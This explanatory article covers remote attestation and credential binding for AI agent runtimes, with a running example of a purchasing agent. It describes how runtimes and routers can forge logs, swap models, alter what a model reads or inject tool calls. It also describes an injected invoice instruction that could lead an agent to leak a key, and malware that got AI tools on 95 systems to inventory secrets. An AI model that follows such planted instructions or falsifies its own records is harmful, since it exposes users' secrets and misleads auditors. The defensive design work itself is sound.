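# How AI agents can prove that their credentials and logs were not tampered with by the runtime

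## What a runtime can falsify, and who checks it

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools and accounts. Companies use agents to answer email, change code and order goods. When an agent pays for an order, the payment service receives a digitally signed request, and if somebody later disputes the payment, an auditor receives a log. Both come from the same program, not directly from the model, and that program runs on a machine that neither the payment service nor the auditor controls. Remote attestation is a family of techniques for finding out from a distance what software a machine is running. With some additions, it can also help an outsider judge whether to believe the signature and the log.

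### The parties, and a payment

The model takes in text and returns text. It holds no keys and opens no network connections. When an agent "pays", the model has produced a tool call, which is a few structured lines that name a tool and its arguments. The runtime, which some authors call a harness, does everything else. It assembles the model's input, carries out the tool call, feeds back the result, usually holds the keys, and writes the log. The operator is the person or organisation that controls the runtime. The host is the machine and system software that the runtime runs on, and it often belongs to a cloud company. The relying party is whoever must decide whether to accept the agent, its action or its log.

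Suppose a furniture maker hires a software company to run a purchasing agent. The agent may pay one named timber supplier up to 5,000 euros in total until 6 p.m. on Friday. The software company is the operator, a cloud provider owns the host, and the payment service that holds the furniture maker's account is the relying party. *Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents* (Hawkins, 2026) proposes a standard form for such permissions. It is an individual Internet-Draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its "authorization scope" must contain an expiry time, a maximum for each payment and a maximum for the total over a stated period. Without the limit on the total, an agent limited to 5,000 euros per payment could pay that amount every hour. The draft makes a list of permitted payees optional, but the furniture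 maker requires one.

The word "agent" on a credential can be ambiguous. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identities of the trained model, the configured agent with its prompt and tools, and a single running process from the authority that a person has delegated to any of them. Thousands of processes can run the same configuration at once. A certificate for a process does not establish which model it calls or what instructions that model received.

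### Hashes, signatures, certificates and nonces

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes this value as a fingerprint that changes if the file does. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry makes its hash differ from the one stored in the next entry.

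To create a digital signature, the signer applies a private key to a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that somebody who could use the private key signed that exact message. An agent's identity key is the private key it uses to authenticate itself to services.

A public key is only a number, so the payment service also needs to know whose it is. A certification authority that the payment service already trusts signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a particular name.

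A signed message stays valid when copied, so an eavesdropper could resend an old one. To prevent this, the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that old messages cannot contain, and asks for a signature that covers it.

### Four kinds of falsification

The most direct abuse is of the identity key. If the key sits in ordinary memory or in a file, the runtime, or an intruder who has taken it over, can copy it to another machine. The payment service will accept payments signed there because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, nothing cryptographic distinguishes one copy of a credential from another. A modified runtime can also leave the key where it is and use it to sign a payment that the model never proposed. The signature is valid in both cases, though the scope limits the damage to one supplier and 5,000 euros.

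Many agents use an API key instead of a key pair. An API key is a secret string sent with each request, so every server that decrypts the request can read it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement of 428 commodity routers, which forward agents' requests to model providers. Eighteen of them abused credentials that passed through, and nine inserted malicious tool calls.

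A runtime can also swap the model. The motive may be to save money, since small models cost less to run, or something benign such as load balancing, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists among the reasons a provider might quietly send a request to a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that substitution was widespread among the unofficial resellers it audited. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model. A runtime can make the switch more easily than a provider can, by calling another endpoint and writing the expected model name into the log. The identity key belongs to the runtime and works the same whichever model produced the tool call.

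Statistical tests can catch some of this falsification from outside the runtime. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests the text an endpoint returns over many requests. When an endpoint answered one request in ten with a substitute, the test detected it with a probability of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on 26 endpoints that made no substitutions. Such a test could help a customer who suspects a supplier of cheating over a month, but it is little help with a single disputed payment, because partial substitution can't be detected from any one response.

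The runtime also controls what the model reads. Suppose the timber invoice is for 480 euros, but the runtime gives the model a copy that shows 4,800, so the model asks to pay 4,800 euros. The amount is within the limit, the supplier is correct, and the request is signed with the identity key. The signature covers the payment order but not the invoice the model read. Even if the service also required a signature over the invoice, the runtime could sign the altered copy.

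Other software on the path has some of the same power. A router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the model provider, so it can read every prompt, response and tool result. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) notes that the agent cannot tell the provider's real response from a substitute. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) considers an attack in which an authorised intermediary makes the agent carry out a different action from the one the model issued, while the transcript still looks plausible to the developer who reads it afterwards. An honest runtime would sign that action without knowing it had been changed.

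Stored memory can be falsified in the same way. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined three command-line agents that store their transcripts in files their own tools can modify. When a session resumed, all three loaded a forged record as though the user had written it. In the payment example, the forged record could be a fake instruction from the furniture maker to settle the account early.

The usual protection for the log is a hash chain. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much it protects in *Hearsay*. They gave the coding tool aider a hash chain over its own record and made it write false entries while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it protects entries only after they are written, and these were false from the start. A signature with the identity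 key would have verified too.

Omissions also happen without dishonesty. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the program rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or one other, the saved records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The researchers noticed only because they kept a second record outside the runtime. They also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the runtime. This finding is a little less certain than the others because language models from two vendors made the judgements, and the human annotators' sample did not include this property. The two models agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, and neither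 found a framework that passed.

### The self-report problem

All of these cases have the same cause. A valid signature proves which key signed, but not what software held the key or what that software did before signing. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes the problem as "the witness is also the suspect". Every field in the agent's record comes from the software that may have falsified it.

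More cryptography of the same sort does not help. A certificate confirms that the key belongs to the purchasing agent, and a nonce confirms that the signature is recent, but both checks still pass if the runtime has been modified. Mihalcea (2026), in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, a draft that an IETF working group took up in July 2026, points out that a compromised machine can still present a valid certificate on network connections in general. The payment service could also ask the runtime for the hash of its own program, but a modified runtime would send the hash of the unmodified program, which is not secret, and sign it with the same identity key.

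The measurement must therefore come from a component that the runtime cannot alter. This component computes or records a hash of what was loaded and signs it with an attestation key that the runtime cannot use. Two kinds of hardware commonly do this. A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates code and its memory so that, by design, the host can neither read nor change them. The hardware can also sign a statement of which code started inside the TEE. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA protect a whole virtual machine in this way, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) names them as the most mature options for agents. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component, often a separate chip, that accumulates hashes of the software a machine loads. It keeps them in registers that the software cannot simply overwrite, and signs the register values on request.

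The TPM relies on another component, such as the firmware that starts the machine, to supply the software's hashes. It does not inspect the software itself, so if that component supplies false hashes, the TPM will sign them.

### The roles in RFC 9334

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the IETF's standard vocabulary for this arrangement. It specifies who produces what and who relies on whom, and most later proposals for agents use its terms. The document is informational and defines no message format.

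| Term | Meaning | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | The device or system whose state is in question | The cloud machine, with the runtime and the attesting component that measures it |
| Evidence | Claims about the attester's state, which the attesting component signs | The runtime's hash and a nonce, under a signature from the attestation key |
| Endorser | A party that vouches for the attesting component | The processor's manufacturer, which certifies the attestation key |
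| Reference values | Values against which the verifier compares the evidence | The hash of the runtime build that a reviewer approved |
| Verifier | The party that appraises the evidence | A checking service that the payment service trusts |
| Attestation result | The verifier's signed verdict | "Genuine processor, approved build" |
| Relying party | The party that acts on the verdict | The payment service |

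Suppose the runtime asks to pay the supplier 480 euros. The payment service obtains a nonce from the verifier and passes it to the cloud machine, where the attesting component uses the attestation key to sign the nonce together with the runtime's hash. The runtime itself may send this evidence over the network, since any change would break the signature. The payment service forwards the evidence to the verifier and does not need to understand it.

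The verifier then uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the attestation key belongs to a genuine processor, checks for the nonce it issued, and compares the hash with the reference value. If all three checks pass, it signs an attestation result and returns it to the payment service. The payment service verifies that signature, then checks the supplier, the running total and the time against its own rules, because approving a runtime does not authorize every payment it requests.

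If somebody had modified the runtime, the hash would differ from the reference value and the verifier would report the mismatch. The modified runtime cannot substitute the right hash, because it cannot sign with the attestation key. It could withhold the evidence, but it would then remain untrusted, because Birkholz and colleagues make distrust the default. It might also present fresh evidence from an unmodified machine, so the evidence must identify the key that signs the payment.

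RFC 9334 calls this route the background-check model because it resembles an employer checking with an applicant's former school. In the alternative passport model, the attester fetches an attestation result, then shows it to one relying party after another. Mihalcea recommends the passport model for large systems and when the relying party cannot reach the verifier, and the background-check model where freshness matters most. Mihalcea's draft gives payment initiation as an example of an action that needs fresh evidence immediately beforehand, even on an already open connection.

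Each step depends on a public key that someone chose to trust in advance, which RFC 9334 calls a trust anchor. The payment service stores the verifier's key, and the verifier stores the manufacturer's. This moves trust to other parties, so it matters who they are. RFC 9334 lets one organisation play several roles. If the software company ran the verifier and chose the reference values, it could approve a runtime that alters invoices, and the payment service would again be relying on a self-report, despite the extra signatures.

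### Credential, software and log

A relying party that wants to believe an agent has three questions to settle, and an answer to one does not answer the others.

To know who could use the credential, the payment service needs proof that the identity key cannot leave its protected place and that only approved software can request a signature. Evidence that the cloud machine is running an approved build is not enough, because someone could be using a copy of the key on a laptop.

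Even if a key never leaves secure hardware, a modified runtime can use that hardware to sign a payment of 4,800 euros. Evidence about what software was running when the agent acted addresses this, but only for the components that were measured. A hash of the runtime program does not cover the model or the prompt unless those were measured too. A matching hash shows that the code is the approved code, and Hawkins warns explicitly against presenting this as proof that the code is correct. Approved code is even weaker evidence of correct behavior for agents than for ordinary programs because, as Kurtz and Krawiecka observe, nobody can fully specify in advance what a reasoning model will do inside a verified environment.

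Zhao follows auditing practice in distinguishing whether the events in a log happened from whether every event was recorded. Signatures and hash chains can show that nobody has changed an entry since it was written, but they can't reveal an event that the runtime never recorded. To find a missing payment, the auditor has to compare the agent's log with a record that the agent's runtime did not write, such as the payment service's list of transfers.

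## Keeping the attestation key apart from the agent's identity key

When the purchasing agent pays the timber supplier, its runtime signs the payment order with the identity key. Using the same key to sign the statement about which runtime is running would be convenient, because the payment service already has the public key and the software company would have only one key to manage.

Identity and attestation need opposite signing rules. The runtime must be able to get identity-key signatures on messages it has written, because it uses those signatures to place orders and log in to services. The attestation key must sign only claims that the attesting component has written.

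The conflict remains even if the single key is kept in hardware. Suppose a security chip used one key to sign both payment orders and reports about the runtime. A modified runtime could write a false report containing the hash of the approved build and submit it to the chip as a payment order. The chip would sign it, and the verifier would receive a forged report with a genuine signature. The chip's designers could prevent this by starting every real report with a fixed prefix and having the chip reject outside messages that start with it. TPMs have a similar rule. But the key would still belong to the chip. A cloud processor runs virtual machines for many customers at once, so its key cannot identify the furniture maker's agent. The agent would also lose its identity whenever the software company moved it to another machine.

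### Self-attestation and separate attestation

W3C's *Web Authentication*, the web standard behind passkeys, deals with the same problem for human logins. An authenticator, such as a security key or a phone, creates a new key pair for each account. The private half, or credential key, signs the user in, so it serves the same purpose as the agent's identity key. When the user registers, the website's operator may also want to know what kind of device made the key, since a key in a protected chip deserves more trust than one in an ordinary file.

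An authenticator with a separate attestation key uses it to sign the new public key and the website's challenge, which serves as a nonce. It also sends a certificate so the website can trace the attestation key to a manufacturer. In basic attestation, devices of the same model often share one attestation key, so the website can identify the model but not the individual device. But anyone who extracts the key from one device can imitate all the others that share it.

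In self-attestation, the authenticator has no separate attestation key and signs the statement with the new credential key. W3C warns that the website then gets no information about where the key came from and no guarantee about how the authenticator works. The signature shows that whoever registered the key could use it, but a script on a laptop could produce the same signature. A runtime that signs a report of its own hash with the agent's identity key is self-attesting in the same way.

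When a separate attestation key signs the registration, the website has no proof that the person registering can use the credential key, which signs nothing at that stage. W3C describes an attacker who learns a victim's credential ID and public key and tries to register them under the attacker's own account. If the website replaces the victim's registration with the new one, the victim may later be signed in to the attacker's account and save data where the attacker can read it. W3C therefore advises websites to reject any credential ID that is already registered. The payment service likewise needs two signatures, one by the attestation key on the agent's public key and one by the identity key on the payment order.

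A website may also receive a certificate chain that ends at a manufacturer it does not trust. The standard still allows the website to accept the credential if it treats the credential as self-attested.

### From AMD's root key to a signed report

AMD SEV-SNP, which protects a whole virtual machine, is an example of a server technology with a separate attestation key. Its attesting component is the AMD Secure Processor, which *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes as a small Arm processor on the same chip as the main cores. The Secure Processor runs its own firmware and starts before the main cores do. Software on the main cores cannot read its internal state, even with full control of the host.

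AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) sets out the chain of keys:

1. The AMD Root Key is the starting point for a product generation. It signs the certificate of the AMD SEV Key.
2. The AMD SEV Key signs the certificate of the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key, or VCEK. The VCEK belongs to one chip running one particular combination of firmware versions.
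3. The VCEK signs the report about a virtual machine.

The verifier needs to store only the root key in advance. It can download the certificates and check each signature in turn, ending with the one on the report. The VCEK's certificate also contains an identifier for the chip and the version numbers of its firmware, which the verifier compares with those in the report.

AMD generates each VCEK certificate when somebody requests it, and the chip takes no part in the request. Customers can request certificates for firmware that AMD has not released yet, so that they can upgrade without delay. This suggests that AMD keeps secrets for every chip that let it derive the chip's future keys. If so, the payment service depends on AMD to protect those secrets as well as to certify the right chips.

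Some cloud providers do not want their customers to identify individual chips. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes an alternative for them, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD derives this key from a seed it holds for the provider, and the provider loads the encrypted key onto its machines. The key's certificate still shows that AMD issued it for a given firmware version, but does not name the chip.

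### How the VCEK depends on the firmware version

A malicious host can reinstall old firmware and exploit a security hole that a later update fixed. In AMD's earlier versions of SEV, this was enough to defeat attestation permanently. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that each chip signed its reports with one fixed key, and the firmware version was only a field in the report. An attacker could install old firmware, extract the key, and sign reports that claimed the newest version. Updating the firmware afterwards did not help because the key stayed the same.

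The VCEK changes with the firmware. Each chip contains a secret root seed. When the chip starts, its boot ROM, which is code that nobody can change after manufacture, hashes the seed repeatedly. The number of hashes depends on the security version of the firmware that it is about to load, which can run from 0 to 255. If H is the hash function and s(v) is the value for version v, then:

s(255) = root seed

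s(v − 1) = H(s(v))

So s(v) is the root seed hashed 255 − v times, and newer firmware gets a value that has gone through fewer hashes. The pattern is easier to see if the highest possible version is 4 instead of 255:

| Firmware version | Value | Number of hashes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | root seed | 0 |
| 3 | H(root seed) | 1 |
| 2 | H(H(root seed)) | 2 |
| 1 | H(H(H(root seed))) | 3 |
| 0 | H(H(H(H(root seed)))) | 4 |

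Suppose the chip is loading version 2. The boot ROM hashes the seed twice, then locks the seed and erases the values for versions 3 and 4 before the firmware starts. An attacker who takes over version 2 can hash its value once to get the value for version 1, and again for version 0. To get the value for version 3, the attacker would have to run the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do. Anyone who has the root seed can compute the value for every version, and Shen and Qin extracted that seed from first-generation SEV-SNP processors.

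In the real procedure, the boot ROM puts a string of zeros in front of s(v), hashes the result, and passes the hash to the next piece of firmware instead of s(v) itself. It also passes s(v − 1), for deriving the older values. The zeros ensure that the current version's value does not match any value in the chain. The next piece of firmware uses what it received as a new starting seed and repeats the process for the piece that follows. The final key therefore depends on the versions of the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode, and an old version of any one of them changes the key.

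AMD lets new firmware derive old keys so that secrets from a previous version can move to the current one. A virtual machine can ask the secure processor for an encryption key derived from the VCEK, and after an update it still needs to decrypt what it saved before. Asad and colleagues write that knowing the VCEK for one version does not reveal the VCEK for any other, which is true for someone who has only the finished signing key. An attacker who controls the firmware also has the values that key was derived from, and can use them to derive the VCEKs for earlier versions.

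This makes it hard for an attacker to inflate the version number in a report. If an attacker who controls version 2 signs a report that lists version 3, the verifier will check the signature against the chip's certificate for version 3. That certificate contains a different public key, so the check fails. If the report lists the true version, 2, the signature passes, and the attacker can put any runtime hash in the report. The verifier therefore has to set a minimum version, without which the scheme does little good, and raise it when AMD fixes a serious hole.

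The version in a report can be lower than the version that is running, because AMD lets the host choose an older version's key for signing. This gives customers time to fetch new certificates after an update. The firmware does not let the host choose a version newer than the one installed. The host can also switch off signing with chip keys, in which case the report has zeros in place of the signature and the verifier must reject it.

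### TPMs and Intel TDX

A TPM also has an endorsement key, which identifies the chip, but it doesn't use this key to sign reports. In W3C's account, the TPM uses the endorsement key to communicate securely with an attestation certification authority. It then generates separate attestation keys, and the authority issues a certificate for each. A relying party sees only the attestation key and its certificate. This protects privacy, since two relying parties that saw the same endorsement key could tell they were dealing with the same machine. But both have to trust the authority that links the attestation keys to the endorsement key.

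Intel TDX splits signing into two steps. The processor first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, checks the report and uses an attestation key, whose certificates lead back to Intel, to sign a version for outsiders. Asad and colleagues consider TDX and SEV-SNP to differ mostly in naming and the details of their firmware interfaces. In both, the virtual machine can add 64 bytes of its own data to the report.

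### Binding the identity key to the report

A report signed with the VCEK identifies the virtual machine image that started and the chip it started on. By itself it says nothing about the key that signs payments. The 64 bytes of user data, which AMD calls REPORT_DATA, make the connection. Software in the virtual machine supplies them, and the secure processor copies them into the report before signing it. A suitable value is:

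REPORT_DATA = SHA-512(nonce ‖ agent's public key)

The symbol ‖ joins two values end to end. SHA-512 is a hash function with a 64-byte output. The nonce should have a fixed length, so nobody can move the boundary between the two values and get the same hash from a different pair.

In the payment example, the approved runtime creates the identity key pair inside the protected virtual machine when it starts. The verifier sends a nonce, which the runtime hashes together with the public key. The runtime requests a report with this hash in REPORT_DATA and sends the report and the public key to the verifier. The verifier recomputes the hash. If it matches REPORT_DATA and the rest of the report is valid, the payment service can accept payment orders signed with that identity key.

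The same field can cover more than a key. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a platform that runs agents in SEV-SNP virtual machines and their models on protected GPUs. Omega's reports include the user's nonce, the hash of a newly generated public key, and the hash of the GPU's attestation report. The user encrypts later requests with a secret agreed through that public key, so only the platform described in the report can read them.

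If the report leaves out the agent's public key, one machine can present another machine's report as its own. Suppose REPORT_DATA contains only the nonce, and the software company runs two machines. Machine A has the approved runtime. Machine B has its own identity key and a modified runtime that alters invoices. When the verifier sends a nonce to B, B forwards it to A. A returns a genuine, fresh report with the approved runtime's hash, and B presents it alongside its own public key. Every check passes, and the payment service accepts payments from B based on a report about A. If the report includes the hash of A's public key, B cannot use it, because B cannot sign with A's private key.

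Leaving out the nonce allows an old report to be replayed. Suppose the runtime saves its identity key to disk so that it can continue after a restart. On Monday the approved build is running and obtains a report containing the hash of its public key. On Thursday somebody restarts the machine with a modified build, which loads the same identity key and presents Monday's report. The public key matches the hash in the report, and the modified build can sign with the corresponding private key. If the verifier had required a new nonce, the machine would have needed a new report, which would have shown the hash of the modified build.

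This attack also works only if the modified build can read the saved identity key, which the runtime can prevent on AMD hardware. When the virtual machine requests an encryption key from AMD's secure processor, it can have the processor derive that key partly from the measurement taken at launch. If the runtime encrypts the identity key with this derived key before saving it, a build with a different measurement gets a different encryption key and cannot decrypt the file.

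The nonce shows when the secure processor signed the report, but not when it measured the virtual machine. SEV-SNP takes that measurement at launch. A report signed on Friday for a machine that started on Monday still contains Monday's hash, even if the software has changed since.

Even with both values in place, a copy of the private key could still exist on another machine. The secure processor also does not check what REPORT_DATA means, so if the approved runtime requests a report for any hash a caller sends, an attacker could get a valid report for their own key. Whoever approves the build therefore has to check that the runtime creates the key itself, never exports it, and requests reports only for that key.

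Since 2024, AMD's firmware has let the host request a report about a virtual machine directly. If the host could fill in REPORT_DATA, it could attach its own key to the measurement of an approved runtime. AMD prevents this by filling the field with zeros in any report the host requests. The report also contains a marker showing where the request came from.

### Where to keep the attestation key

A certificate that names an attestation key does not always show how the key is protected. The four main places to keep such a key give very different protection.

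The weakest place to keep the attestation key is the process in which the agent's tools run. Many agents can run shell commands and read files. If the key is in a file they can read, a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice could lead the agent to send the key to someone else. The signature then protects a claim only against people who have never had access to the agent.

The runtime can do somewhat better by running the tools in a sandbox and keeping the key outside it. This stops a misled agent from signing false claims about itself, but a modified runtime can still sign them, and the runtime is what the payment service doubts.

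A separate process with higher privileges can measure the runtime and sign the result, while the operating system stops the runtime from reading that process's memory. This protects against an intruder who controls only the runtime, but not against the software company, whose administrators can replace the process or copy its key. In the blog post *Layer 1 is identity, Layer 2 is attestation*, the developer Marques makes a similar argument about agents and recommends a signing server or proxy that the agent does not control. A proxy that carries the agent's traffic can sign what it observes, but a server that signs whatever the runtime sends only adds its signature to the runtime's own report.

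Hardware keeps the key away from the runtime, the operator's administrators and the host's software. The remaining risks are flaws in the secure processor's firmware, physical attacks on the machine, and mistakes or misconduct by the manufacturer. Hardware also monitors less than a privileged process does. For example, SEV-SNP's measurement covers the image that starts the virtual machine, but not programs that load later.

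Omega combines hardware attestation with a software TPM. It uses the four privilege levels that SEV-SNP provides inside a virtual machine, with 0 the highest. A small trusted monitor runs at level 0, the software that manages the agents runs at level 1, and the agents run at level 2. The hardware measures the monitor, which contains the TPM. The TPM records hashes of the management software as it loads. Bodea and colleagues chose this arrangement so that neither the agents nor the management software could change those records. The host cannot replace the monitor undetected, because the hardware's measurement would change.

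The verifier can tell which level a report was made for. The secure processor accepts requests only for the requester's own level or a less privileged one, so an agent at level 2 cannot obtain a report marked level 0. To enforce this, it gives each level its own key for sending requests. All four keys start out on the same page of memory, and Asad and colleagues explain that the privileged software erases the level 0 key after starting up. Otherwise the guest operating system could use that key to pass as level 0.

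| Where the attestation key is | What it protects against | What can still produce a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| The process that runs the agent's tools | Outsiders who do not have the key | The agent, any tool it runs, and everything below in this table |
| The runtime, outside the tools' sandbox | A misled agent or a malicious tool | A modified runtime, the operator, the host |
| A separate privileged process | An intruder who controls only the runtime | The operator's administrators and the host, unless hardware protects and measures the process |
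| Hardware | A modified runtime, the operator's administrators, the host's software | Firmware flaws, physical attacks, the manufacturer |

Who can use the keys matters much more than how many there are. If a runtime stores the identity key and the attestation key as files, anyone who takes over the runtime has both, even if each key has its own certificate. The second key has some minor uses, since the software company can replace one key without the other, and nobody can pass off a payment signature as an attestation. But the payment service learns nothing new from it about whether the runtime can be trusted. W3C notes that authenticators without meaningful protection for an attestation key typically use self-attestation. Self-attestation is also the better choice for an agent in the same position, because the payment service can at least see that only the runtime backs the attestation.

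## Issuing credentials only to a runtime that has been checked

Many agents use API keys in place of an identity key. These API keys are bearer tokens, so they work for anyone who holds them. They are usually stored in configuration files or environment variables, which other programs running under the same user account can generally read.

### How agents lose credentials

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript programs. Nx's *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account, describes how attackers stole the token used to publish it. For four hours on 26 August 2025, the attackers distributed versions of Nx that searched each user's computer for secrets and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked secrets in public code, counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of those repositories (*The Nx s1ngularity attack*, 2025). About half still worked at the time.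 Two days after the theft, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets.

The malware also told AI tools on 366 systems to look for secrets and write an inventory file. The tools on 95 of those systems produced the file, and GitGuardian thinks many of the others refused.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) gives a figure of 1,079 developer machines for this attack. GitGuardian's own summary does too, but its detailed count is of 1,079 repositories, so the number of machines is less certain.

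Agents often reach other services through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) used a language model to classify the README files of 5,205 repositories. About 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens, while 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing temporary tokens with limited permissions. Of the API keys, 79% reached the server through environment variables.

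Ganesan and others cite this as a survey of 5,205 servers, but about 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server. Skverer puts the sample at about 19% of an estimated 20,000 servers, which would be roughly 3,800. The language model could not classify the type of credential used by 26.4% of these servers, so the share with static keys may be higher than 53%. Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells products for managing such credentials.

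MCP has supported OAuth since March 2025, but Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many services behind MCP servers do not, so users still have to supply long-term API keys. Astrix offers a free tool that fetches the key from a vault when the server starts. This keeps the key out of configuration files, but the tool puts it in an environment variable, and nothing checks what software will receive it.

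### Issuing a credential after a check

A safer method is to check the runtime before giving it a credential, and to make that credential useless without a private key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with existing standards, in a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). An IETF working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) had adopted the draft by September 2026. AIMS treats agents as workloads, which are running programs that have to log in to other programs.

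Every agent in AIMS has exactly one WIMSE identifier. It names a trust domain, such as the software company's, followed by a path such as "purchasing/timber". SPIFFE, a widely deployed system for identifying workloads, uses identifiers of this kind. The identifier is public and proves nothing by itself, so an issuer has to sign a credential that connects it to a key. With hardware attestation, the purchasing agent would get its credential as follows:

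1. The runtime creates the identity key pair in a protected virtual machine and sends the issuer a fresh hardware report that covers the public key.
2. The issuer, or a verifier it trusts, checks the report against the reference value for the approved build.
3. If the report passes, the issuer signs a credential containing the agent's identifier, its public key and an expiry time, perhaps one hour away.
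4. The runtime sends this credential with each payment order, along with a new signature made with the identity key.

Someone who copies the credential cannot use it, because step 4 requires the private key. The signature can be a WIMSE proof token, which contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the credential. These fields limit replay but do not include the payment order. Another option, an HTTP message signature, also covers a hash of the request's content, so a proxy along the way could not change 480 euros to 4,800 without invalidating the signature. One SPIFFE format, the JWT-SVID, is still a bearer token, so it would be a poor choice for payments.

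AIMS forbids giving the model any access to credentials, but keeping private keys in hardware is optional.

The check before issuance is optional in much the same way. The March 2026 version of the draft had a separate attestation layer, in which an attesting component gathered information about the workload for the issuer to verify. In July, Kasselman and colleagues replaced it with "posture assessment" at each issuance and renewal. The issuer may use hardware evidence, configuration data or an assertion from the operator. The draft doesn't require a particular form of evidence or kind of verifier, so a credential can follow AIMS whether it is backed by a signed hardware report or only by the operator's assertion.

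The payment service normally sees only the credential, so it has to find out who runs the issuer and what the issuer checks. AIMS also lets a credential carry attestation evidence, which the payment service could require.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, put the approved configuration in the credential. The agent's organisation lists the approved model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. The receiving organisation compares this list with a signed report of what the agent is running. In a simulation, these checks raised the share of model swaps stopped from 0% to 100%, and of altered system prompts from 27% to 100%. But the simulation compared values within one program, without signed reports or hardware evidence. The results show that the comparison catches a mismatch when the report is truthful, but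 a modified runtime could falsely report the approved model.

Agents often do not have credentials of their own. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an exploratory draft by an author at Anthropic that does not represent the company's position, explains that the person who creates an agent usually cannot set up credentials at the services it will use. All of a customer's agents then share one credential, and the service cannot tell which of them acted. Carleton proposes that the platform hosting the agents sign a short-lived statement for each one. A service that trusts the platform then accepts the agent on first contact. The statement identifies the agent but provides little information about its runtime, because the draft leaves attestation out of scope. It is also still a bearer token, and Carleton lists proof of key possession as future work.

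Lombardo's *Assembly Required* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake among the services that already accept short-lived credentials in place of API keys. A runtime may therefore be able to call a model without storing a long-term secret.

### Releasing a stored secret

Other services accept only an API key, which the runtime cannot create for itself. In that case, a key service can store the API key and release it only to a machine with an approved measurement.

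The runtime creates a temporary encryption key pair and includes the hash of the public key in its hardware report. The key service checks the report, encrypts the API key with that public key and sends the encrypted key back through the host. The host cannot decrypt it, because only the protected virtual machine has the private key.

The API key is still a bearer token after it is released, so the approved build must keep it out of logs and away from the agent's tools. If a reviewer later finds a flaw in that build, the key service can refuse the next request, but it cannot take back a key it has already released, so someone has to replace that key at the payment service. Whoever administers the key service may also be able to read the keys it stores.

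However, the method works with services that don't support attestation, and a replacement machine can obtain the same key after a failure. If the credential is a signing key, the key service can keep it and sign requests from machines it has checked, instead of releasing the key to them.

### The Agent Authenticator's keys and levels

Ganesan's design borrows from passkeys, whose private keys work at only one website and often stay in secure hardware. An agent cannot use an ordinary passkey because a person has to approve every login, usually with a touch or a PIN. The Agent Authenticator replaces most of those approvals with a permission that a person signs in advance.

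The authenticator is a program that runs separately from the agent, with its own privileges. On a laptop it uses a TPM or Apple's Secure Enclave. In the cloud it runs beside the agent or as a key service in a protected environment. The design has four kinds of key, and the model cannot access any of them.

| Key | Where it is | What it does | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | A person's passkey | Signs permissions and approves individual actions | Long-term |
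| Authenticator identity key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Identifies the authenticator | The life of the device or cloud environment |
| Agent credential key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Authenticates one agent to one service | On a laptop, until the permission expires or somebody revokes it; in the cloud, one task |
| Evidence key | The authenticator's secure hardware | Signs the action log | Replaced periodically |

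The agent credential key corresponds to the identity key in the payment example. The agent has a different credential key for each service, so its key for the payment service does not work on the timber supplier's website.

A verifier reduces the hardware evidence to one of four assurance levels.

| Level | How the keys are protected | What the level establishes about the runtime |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 | A TEE that also isolates the agent's code | The hardware has measured it |
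| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM | Nothing, because the host's software is not isolated |
| AL1 | A system keystore without hardware isolation, or only a cloud workload identity | Nothing |
| AL0 | Ordinary software | Nothing |

At AL2, a thief cannot copy the key to another machine, but a modified runtime can still use it through the authenticator. The payment service should therefore require AL3.

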